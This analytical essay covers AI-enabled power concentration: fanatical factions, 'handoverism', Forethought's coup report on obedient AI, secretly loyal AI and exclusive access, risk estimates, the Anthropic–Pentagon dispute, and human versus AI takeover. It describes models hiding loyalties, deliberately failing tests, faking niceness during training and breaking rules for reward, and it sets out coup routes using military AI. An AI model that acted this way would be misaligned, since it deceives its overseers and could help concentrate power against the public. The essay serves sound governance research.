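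The definition also makes the finding partly circular, because readiness to use extreme violence is one of the three marks and anyone who organises a massacre already has it. The essay partly addresses this by pointing out that Hitler, Lenin and Mao showed the marks years before they took power. Hitler published his racial certainties and his case for violence in 1925, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. An observer could have seen the danger in advance, although identifying these three men is easier in hindsight.

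A list of atrocities also can't show how often fanaticism leads to one. The authors use surveys about support for ideological violence to estimate, very roughly, that 500 million to 1 billion people today are fanatics, and nearly all of them will never kill anyone. A planner needs to know what a fanatical group would do with enormous power. The few groups that have had such power give good reason for alarm, but there are too few of them to estimate a probability.

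### A survey about eternal punishment

The paper also reports a survey meant to estimate how many people would want the wicked to suffer without limit. Of the 3,082 adults surveyed in six countries, 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale, then said how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain and what share of humanity deserves to suffer it forever.

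Many participants contradicted themselves, so the strict measure counts only those who agreed with a statement (5 or higher on the scale), chose "forever", and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this fate. The table gives the range across countries.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it for all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
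| I would create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

A country's main religion doesn't explain the pattern. Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim, is in the lower group, while China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the higher one. Participants who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism and on several questions about fanaticism, but the correlations were modest (0.25 for sadism, 0.26 to 0.37 for fanaticism).

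These percentages are rough. The authors recruited participants online, so the samples don't represent whole countries, and the statements may have meant different things in different languages. Some people may have clicked through quickly to earn more per hour. If the six countries contributed equally to the final sample, each had about 180 participants, and 12 percent of one country's sample is about 22 people.

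Even an accurate survey might not predict conduct, because people can agree with a statement about hell without having to act on it. The authors accept this and hope that participants wouldn't act on their answers, but worry that advanced AI could one day make it easy to do so. We can infer little about any particular leader from the survey, since the people who run governments and AI companies aren't a random sample of the public. But the results make it harder to assume that only a few notorious tyrants could want such a thing.

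### Why a faction is hard to bargain with

Most strategies for a leader with a small lead rely on an agreement to slow down. Rivals can usually find something to trade, but fanatics treat some values as sacred and regard any concession as betrayal. For example, two groups that each demand sole control of the same holy site can't divide it the way two companies can share a market.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a fanatical faction could easily have an enmity above 1, meaning it would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. A wider lead would not make the faction willing to let anyone else win.

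Agreements with fanatics are also fragile. Someone who thinks the other side is evil has more reason to carry out a threat against it than to keep a promise to it, so fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises. Fanatics can still make deals that suit them. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. An agreement about AI with such a leader would have to rely on inspections and penalties, and it would last only as long as the faction found it useful.

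### Permanent rule and obedient AI

An AI-supported dictatorship is more likely to be permanent under an ideological faction than under an ordinary autocrat, who may not care what happens a century after his death. Fanatics who believe the truth is already known would consider every change a heresy and try to bind their successors. The essay adds that life extension or digital copies of brains might let the same rulers stay in power forever, which is much more speculative.

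The most totalitarian regimes have not fallen to internal protest. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would have no foreign army to fear. A faction might also last without dominating other countries. If advanced AI favours defenders, outsiders may be unable to stop a fanatical state from tormenting its own people, much as nuclear weapons now protect North Korea. A strategist who welcomes an advantage for defenders should count this as one of its drawbacks.

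Large-scale cruelty has so far needed human helpers, and an AI with intent alignment could replace them. Better alignment makes a good outcome more likely under a decent leader, but it would also give a fanatical faction what it wants. If the faction wants its enemies to suffer forever, that outcome would be worse than extinction. The essay therefore suggests that the worst futures may come from obedient AI rather than from AI that escapes control. Failed alignment would not be safe either, since an AI could pick up its makers' hatred without being under their control.

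A more ambitious form of alignment would have the AI do what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer. This might help with people who are merely mistaken, but the essay doubts that it would reform a fanatic. Someone who wishes to be more devout may regard open-minded reflection as a corruption of his real self. The essay imagines the ruler of a theocracy who gains control of superintelligent AI in 2040 after overseeing thousands of executions. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his interests might spare him that and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

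That argument is more convincing for lifelong leaders than for followers. The essay itself says that many fanatics are capable of reform, and nobody has seen an AI with superhuman knowledge and patience try to change their minds.

AI companies can also train a model to follow written principles, as Anthropic does, instead of the wishes of each user. This protects the public only if reasonable people choose the principles. A faction that took control of the company could replace them with its own doctrine, or leave them in place and secretly train the model to be loyal to the faction.

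### Violence in the name of liberal ideas

Some readers of the essay object that confident liberal and technocratic doctrines can be dangerous too. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communist purges in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. The United States encouraged the purges and provided intelligence support while presenting liberal democracy as a universal path to freedom. On this view, anyone looking for obvious zealots will miss people who regard their own doctrine as common sense.

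The essay's defenders, including its authors, reply that those killings were driven by fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means of defeating communism. They argue that American officials were therefore violating liberal principles and had to hide their actions from Congress and the public. Critics answer that communists excuse Stalin in much the same way. The authors respond that the cases differ because concentrating power in one party is central to Leninism, while liberalism calls for courts, elections and a free press that can expose and correct abuses.

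The first reply risks making the theory impossible to refute, since any doctrine that inspires a massacre can be called fanatical afterwards. The point about courts and elections is stronger, but it is a reason to credit institutions at least as much as beliefs. A group of sincere liberals with a decisive strategic advantage could escape those institutions. Planners should therefore look for the three marks in doctrines they like, including the belief that their own country must win the AI race at any cost.

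### The dispute over handing control to AI

In November 2026, AI executives and writers argued over "handoverism", the belief that humanity should let a superintelligent AI direct its future. The belief is unusual, acting on it would affect everyone, and some of its supporters reportedly work at leading AI companies. This makes it a useful test of whether the three marks can distinguish fanaticism from a merely startling opinion.

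Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cites people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who describe a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also mentions an old company slide that envisioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. But Amodei has said that there will be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

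Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

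Observers disagree about Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and doubts that the 2023 slide went through full corporate approval.

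The blogger Scott Alexander has made one of the clearest statements in favour of handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Opponents include Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, who called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, has also disavowed handover.

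Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo met one such AI developer, who expected AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. The developer said that he would have preferred a different outcome but feared extinction more.

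These examples show some certainty, but mostly about what will happen, whereas a fanatic is certain about what is right and won't allow questions. Alexander's proposal depends on first establishing that the AI is aligned, and the developer Teslo met sounded resigned rather than zealous. Ball says he despises the silent consensus but admits that he could be wrong, so he has the kind of strong conviction that the essay does not count as fanaticism.

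None of these statements divides humanity into the sacred and the evil. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", which is a complaint about competitors' slogans. No one quoted in the dispute proposes using violence or seizing power to bring about a handover. On the public evidence, handoverism lacks two of the marks and has at most a weak form of the third. That judgement would change if supporters began planning a handover in secret or treating colleagues who objected as enemies. Statements are weak evidence, and commercial rivals in this dispute also have reasons to exaggerate.

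A belief can be dangerous without being fanatical. Teslo reports hearing people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Someone who held that view calmly and hated nobody could do as much harm as a fanatic if they controlled the leading AI. Teslo doesn't think the view is common. It is also very different from Alexander's view, which is meant to benefit humanity.

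Handover also matters to any strategy that expects the leader to give power back, because a leader who passed power to an AI would not be returning it to the public and might be unable to reverse the decision. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. Amodei's stated answer is democratic control, but Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for maintaining that control once superintelligence exists. He considers every alternative to handover at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

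## When a leader uses its AI to seize power

A leader can seize power without having been reckless, authoritarian or fanatical beforehand. An elected president or the head of a well-regarded company might have a clean record on everything an observer could check, but have earned it while still needing other people. A president needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and a chief executive needs engineers, but neither needs these people's consent once AI can do their work.

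Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In this report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. They consider AI that outperforms top experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

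"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three mechanisms: AI workers that are loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. How dangerous these are depends partly on how far one project is ahead of the others, and on how much more access a few people inside a project have than their colleagues.

### AI workers loyal to one leader

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obey one person would remove that obstacle. That person wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

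Forethought doesn't expect developers to build slavishly obedient AI by default, because military purchases will get a lot of scrutiny. But an army could end up with it anyway. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads military officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to obey both him and the law without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

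The ambiguity is hard to remove. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking the law, and the robots would have to side with one of them. People may also be reluctant to let weapons judge whether an order is legal, but robots that never refuse an order can't stop a coup.

Obedient AI could do similar damage in the civil service. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A president with cheap and loyal AI officials could enforce neglected laws only against opponents, and no human official would be able to refuse or tell a journalist.

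A wider lead between AI projects matters less for this mechanism than for the other two, because a head of state could buy obedient systems from any of several suppliers. A wide lead over foreign rivals might reduce the danger, since fear of falling behind is a major reason to deploy robots before deciding whom they obey. Concentration of power within an institution clearly increases the danger. Each soldier or official whom AI replaces leaves fewer people who could refuse orders, and the danger is greatest if one person also decides how to configure the replacements.

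### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely culprit, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also be responsible. The executive would first replace human researchers with AI systems that follow orders. Those systems would then build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until a compromised version reached the army. Inspecting the AI when the army buys it may be too late, because the AI might already be trying to pass the inspection.

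Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. When the report appeared in April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover. Creating it also took a lot of technical work, so an executive would have struggled to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. If AI did that work, there would be no human witnesses. It is less clear that detection will become harder, because detection methods will improve too. Forethought worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

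A wider lead between projects makes hidden loyalties much more dangerous. A company far enough ahead could become both the main supplier of AI for military systems and the only organisation able to check that AI. If several companies were about equally advanced, they could use their AIs to inspect each other's, and would have a commercial reason to find faults. Concentration of control within the company matters earlier, when the loyalty is trained into the AI. An executive has to deceive or recruit some of the engineers who read the training code, unless AI has replaced them all.

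### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Even if robots never replace soldiers, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if AI is as efficient as the human brain by then. The danger is that only one group would have that much help, since many groups with it could keep each other in check.

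The number of leading projects may shrink because training costs keep rising, because the first project to automate AI research may pull further ahead of the rest, or because a government merges them for security reasons. The front-runner could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotaging them.

Access may also narrow inside a project, often for good reasons. A company that builds an AI able to design weapons should probably keep it from most employees. But the chief executive can demand an exemption, and a head of state can demand one on grounds of national security. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a sensible precaution from the first step of a power grab, since both deny nearly everyone access to a dangerous system.

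A wider lead increases this risk more directly than it does the others, because a nine-month lead gives the leader nine months of access to capabilities nobody else has. Depending on how concentrated control is within the project, thousands of people may share that access or only a handful. In the worst case, outsiders wouldn't know the lead existed. In April 2025, no rule required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally, and a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests.

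### From an advantage to a coup

The three mechanisms reinforce each other. Forethought illustrates this with a story in which the US government merges advanced AI development into one project in 2030 and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

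The fictional Reeves begins with a fear that many decent people would share, so he might well have passed a background check. The report suggests that many real plotters might be opportunists who would act only if they found they could. Evidence about a leader's intentions is of limited use against such a person, who may not intend to seize power until the opportunity arises.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI.

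| Method | What the plotter needs first | Who is well placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the order openly | Military robots that put one person's orders above the law | A head of state or senior commander |
| Activate a hidden loyalty | Military robots that contain compromised AI | An executive at the company that supplied the AI |
| Hack the army's robots | Far better hacking ability than anyone else | Anyone with exclusive access to the best AI |
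| Build a private army | AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers | A company head or a senior official |

A private army is the only method that would work in a country whose own forces had no autonomous weapons, and it would also need the most industrial capacity. In the report's example, a company first earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build a swarm of tiny drones.

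AI could also help with older methods of seizing power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups often succeed by making victory look inevitable. In one scenario, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. An elected leader could instead use AI advice that others don't have to win elections, find legal loopholes and remove checks on their power one at a time.

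A leader may seize power without a recognisable coup. Hadshar argues, in an interview published by Qureshi, that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. Such a takeover would be harder to resist than a military coup because there would be no obvious moment to object.

These accounts describe how a leader could seize power, but nobody has seen it happen. The scenarios require AI well beyond what existed in 2025 and assume that the defenders react slowly. The report proposes ways to make a seizure harder, including audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of the strongest systems.

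### A 23 percent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay posted under the name nonplus and carried by Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The essay's two largest routes are A1, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and D2, in which the elected head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The risk from routes that involve only a company leader is lower, about 8 percent in total, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could step in. If the routes don't overlap, all the others add up to about 15 percentage points.

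The figures combine gut estimates with the output of a simple model. The model's inputs are gut estimates on narrower questions, so it can make a person's opinions more consistent but can't supply missing evidence. Such results are also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If a route to power requires four steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole route has a 6 percent chance. If each step's chance is 60 percent instead, a difference few people can judge by gut feeling, the total is 13 percent.

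nonplus gives wide ranges and acknowledges the guesswork. A planner can't safely use the difference between 23 percent and, say, 15 percent to choose a policy. The order of the routes is more useful, because the author gives a reason for it that others can examine.

The assumptions also matter when comparing the estimate with others. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 percent chance of being solved if it does, should multiply 23 percent by both, which gives about 9 percent. That figure leaves out cases in which a plotter seizes power with AI that only seems aligned. According to the coups report, such a plotter might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

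The 23 percent figure is also not the chance of an AI-enabled coup, because a general who used AI to seize one country for ten years would have staged a coup without controlling humanity's future. A ruling party with 200 powerful officials might control that future but exceed the 25-person limit, although anyone outside the party would probably still consider it a human takeover.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

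The low figure for company leaders depends on governments being able to stop them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, argues that governments can, because a government starts with far more force than any company, can monitor what the company does, and can take control of it or threaten to. The US government has already shown some of this power by taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Amodei also ranks AI companies as the least worrying of the four kinds of actor he considers.

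Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company might escape this control. As AI makes fraud, hacking and propaganda faster and subtler, police forces and armies will need AI to defend against them. If takeoff is fast, a company that is only a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have systems that neither governments nor rival AI could defend against. People might then have only the company's own AI to protect them from those systems.

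Such a company could sell the government AI that was actually loyal to the company's own chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the whole government. It could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Keeping several companies at the same level would reduce this danger, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe.

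These arguments are compatible if they apply at different times. The state is stronger at first, so the dispute is about whether it would notice and act while it still was. Suppose that a company needs twelve months to get from the first clear warning sign to being able to resist its government. If officials take four months to notice, three to agree on a response and two to carry it out, they succeed with three months to spare. If AI progress is twice as fast, the company needs only six months, and the same officials, who need nine, are too late. Four months is not an implausibly long time to notice, given that OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare portal.

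Intelligence may not translate easily into force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest, and criticises a scenario of Cotra's in which AI agents take over a company and then governments that depend on it. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, so the argument applies only partly to human plotters. A chief executive already has legal control of the data centres, plenty of money and customers inside the government, but can also be arrested.

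The government also has to want to stop the company. In nonplus's D2 route, the head of government is the company's partner, providing legal authority while the company provides the AI. The state's power over companies then offers no protection, because one of the plotters controls it.

### The first AGI project as a world government

If nobody stops the leading project, it might become a world government without having planned to. Forethought's research note begins with the fact that whoever builds artificial general intelligence has to choose the principles it will follow. Someone also has to settle unclear cases and approve any changes. The obvious choice for that role is the project's own board, which would then have ultimate control over the AI and its successors.

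If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, that board could have a decisive strategic advantage. The note suggests that the project could automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders. But it would be free to refuse, so for a time one project would decide what happened to everyone.

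To seize power with its AI, a leader needs progress that is very fast, lasts a long time and doesn't depend much on outsiders. If bottlenecks slow the project down, competitors will catch up and existing governments will carry on. Other countries could also demand access to the AI by threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips. According to the note, a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. A single country's project is harder to stop, and a consortium of countries is harder still, since it would have more force and might include the whole chip supply chain.

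Nevertheless, the note concludes that this scenario makes a government project more desirable than a private one. Nobody designed company boards to govern a society, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board after gaining control of AGI. Ideally, several democracies would run the project under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

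The note limits membership to democracies partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join such a project, 31 percent did. The difference supports the restriction, but 31 percent is still high enough that a member might not remain a democracy.

These recommendations seem to conflict with the coups report, which advises governments against a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. The note covers what a project should look like if it is going to become a world government, but a planner also has to consider how likely each type is to become one. Suppose a private project has a 10 percent chance of becoming a world government and an 80 percent chance of being autocratic if it does. The risk of a world autocracy is then 8 percent.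 If a single government's project is half as likely to be autocratic, at 40 percent, but has a 30 percent chance of becoming a world government, the risk is 12 percent. For a democratic consortium with a 40 percent chance of becoming a world government and a 15 percent chance of being autocratic if it does, the risk is 6 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of governments involved could matter more than whether the project is public or private. The note is a work in progress with weakly held conclusions, and it covers only the world-government scenario. Its view of companies doesn't independently support the 8 percent estimate, since both come from Forethought's circle and rely on the same argument about what governments can do.

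### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over who sets the terms for military AI. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with negotiations over a $200 million contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor.

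The government did much more than end the negotiations. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the official record justifying them "slim".

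The courts disagreed about whether to intervene. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes her as saying that punishing the company for publicising the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation, made under another law, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital AI.

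On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again, this time permanently. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security. On 3 September, OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the Pentagon still classed the company as a supply chain risk.

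Anthropic won in court but did not regain the Pentagon as a customer. MeriTalk points out that the ruling didn't require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's technology. By June, the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to competing AI providers, and the president's directive set 29 September as the deadline for removing the rest of Anthropic's software from defence networks.

Both sides had a reasonable claim to decide. An elected government can argue that a private supplier should not set military policy, and a company can decline to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous. The Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses is not evidence that anyone there was planning a coup, but the uses that Anthropic excluded would help someone seize power, since autonomous weapons can replace soldiers and mass surveillance can identify opponents.

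The dispute mostly supports the view that a state can control a company. The government imposed heavy penalties within days, while Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from one court. In a fast takeoff, six months might be longer than the whole contest. The coups report recommends terms of service as a safeguard against misuse, on the grounds that governments can't unilaterally change the terms for AI they buy. The dispute casts doubt on this safeguard, because the Pentagon could buy from another company without changing Anthropic's terms.

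If Anthropic had had a two-year lead, it would have been much harder to replace. The Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, fight using weaker AI or take control of the company. Competition kept Anthropic from dictating terms to an elected government, but it also meant the government could find another supplier after Anthropic refused.

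## Working out whether a wider lead helps

A short calculation can weigh the safety work that a wider lead makes possible against the unchecked power it may give the leader.

Let *p* be the chance of avoiding loss of control. Let *q* be the chance that the leader then gains unchecked power. Let *v* be the value of that outcome, on a scale where a future with shared power is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0. The expected value is

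*p* × (1 − *q* + *qv*).

The part in brackets is the average value of a future in which humans keep control. To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose that *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1 with a narrow lead, and that *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.5 with a wide one. These numbers imply the following chances, including for a leader that gets a wide lead but doesn't use it for safety, so that *p* stays at 0.6.

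| Outcome | Narrow lead | Wide lead | Wide lead, not spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Leader has unchecked power | 6% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Shared power | 54% | 37.5% | 30% |

If the leader would rule almost as well as a society with shared power, so that *v* is 0.9, the narrow lead is worth 0.59 and the wide one 0.71, so widening the lead helps. If *v* is 0.2, the narrow lead is worth 0.55 and the wide one 0.45, so widening it does harm.

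The wide lead breaks even when *v* is about 0.52. It prevents loss of control in 15 cases out of 100 but adds 31.5 cases of unchecked power. Dividing 15 by 31.5 gives 0.48, so widening the lead is worthwhile only if the value of the leader's rule is less than 0.48 below that of shared power. For a leader with a *v* of 0.2, the wide lead would have to raise *p* to 0.92 to break even.

If the leader doesn't use its lead to reduce the risk of losing control, widening the lead never helps while *v* is below 1. It turns some futures where power is shared into futures where the leader rules, without preventing any loss of control.

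An estimate of *q* should be conditional on humans having kept control, since *p* already covers the other cases. nonplus's 23 percent estimate is conditional on that, but not on any particular lead.

In practice, *p* and *q* affect each other. In a comment on Forethought's coups report, its co-author Lukas Finnveden argues that someone who attempts a coup with AI would probably also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. If misaligned AI seized power in a fifth of the cases where the leader would otherwise gain unchecked power, the break-even *v* would rise from 0.52 to about 0.65.

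### When better alignment makes things worse

If losing control of AI is assigned a value of 0, unchecked power is worth less than 0 when the leader would do something worse with it. The clearest example is a fanatical faction that wants its enemies to suffer forever.

Suppose *v* is −2 and the leader has a wide lead. The bracketed part of the formula is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2), or −0.5, so a future under human control is, on average, worse than loss of control. The total is −0.3 when *p* is 0.6 and −0.375 when *p* is 0.75. Better alignment lowers the total because obedient AI gives this leader more chances to carry out its plans.

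With a narrow lead, the same leader has only a 10 percent chance of gaining unchecked power. The average future under human control is then worth 0.7, so better alignment still helps even though *v* is negative. Better alignment does harm only when *v* is below −(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is −1 when *q* is 0.5 and −9 when *q* is 0.1. Limiting a bad leader's power therefore also makes alignment research safer.

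### Choosing a value for v

A planner can estimate *v* more easily by listing what the leader might do with its power than by choosing a number directly. Suppose the planner thinks a company has a 40 percent chance of giving power back (worth about 1), a 40 percent chance of keeping power and ruling tolerably (worth 0.6), and a 20 percent chance of ruling cruelly (worth −1). The average is 0.44, slightly below the break-even point. If cruel rule is worth −3 instead, the average falls to 0.04. The least likely outcome can affect the average most, and a leader's past conduct provides the least evidence about that outcome.

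A future of shared power might also include wars, mismanagement and many bad governments. Its value is set at 1 only as a standard of comparison. Someone who expected several powers with advanced AI to destroy each other might value a benevolent ruler above 1. In that case, widening the lead could help even if the leader never used it for safety.

The value *v* also depends on how the leader gets power. An AI project might become dominant because nobody else kept up, whereas someone who plots a coup has to want power enough to break the law for it, and would probably be a worse ruler. A planner who bases *v* on the typical company executive will set it too high for an executive who has staged a coup.

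### Davidson's comparison of takeovers

Tom Davidson, another co-author of the coups report, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that rule by a human usurper could be worse than rule by AI. If he is right, *v* is below the value of loss of control.

Davidson's argument starts from the expectation that future AI systems will meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Humans fall far short of these standards, partly because evolution rewarded selfishness and cruelty when they brought an advantage, as everyday life still does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor what an AI does, and even what it thinks, far more closely than society can monitor a person.

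But a randomly chosen human or a typical AI wouldn't necessarily seize power, so the comparison should be between the people and the AIs that would. Both groups are probably worse than average. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 people in a position to take over are callous, and that half of the callous people and 5 percent of the rest would do so. That gives 5 callous rulers and 4.5 others, so more than half of the rulers would be callous.

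Davidson expects human usurpers to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some might also be sadistic or want revenge, which seems less likely in an AI, even one with strange values. But people often mistreat others to gain or keep power. A ruler with complete security and enormous wealth would have less reason to, and might behave better than their rise to power suggested.

The same selection could count even more heavily against AI. People know roughly what other people want but much less about what a future AI will want, so its values could turn out far better or far worse than expected. If only the AIs with the worst values seized power, that uncertainty would make AI takeover look worse than human takeover.

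However, Davidson doubts that bad values are the main cause. An AI that seizes power has clearly not learned to accept human correction, but its developers might still have given it mostly good goals. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. Davidson also expects a superhuman AI to avoid huge mistakes, such as mishandling threats, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too. On balance, he leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

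His main reservation is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, with relatively little training in kindness and honesty. They could acquire drives such as finishing on schedule and doing nothing unnecessary, and then fill the future with activity that has almost no value to humans. There is some evidence for this concern. Rendall and colleagues, citing investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, write that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

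A small change in wording shows another weakness. The first version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, which Davidson posted as rough notes in January 2025, describes developers rewarding AI only for being nice and helpful. The later version describes them rewarding it for *appearing* nice and helpful. An AI with terrible goals could appear nice throughout its training because that was the best way to avoid correction. Critics raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of the first version. It undermines the comparison of averages, since good behaviour would then reveal little about a very capable AI's goals.

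Experiments with games don't settle the matter. A reader replying to Davidson's notes quoted one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for humans. In another, GPT-4o agents ended up not cooperating with each other at all after several generations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents formed cooperative groups. Nothing was at stake for these models, and they were much weaker than today's.

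The LessWrong critics also argue that AI takeover is much more likely than a human dictatorship to end in extinction. Most of what people want, whether love or fearful obedience, involves other people, so a dictator would probably keep some alive, and survivors could one day recover. One reply is that past conquerors needed others to work and fight for them, but a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might not want the rest of humanity around.

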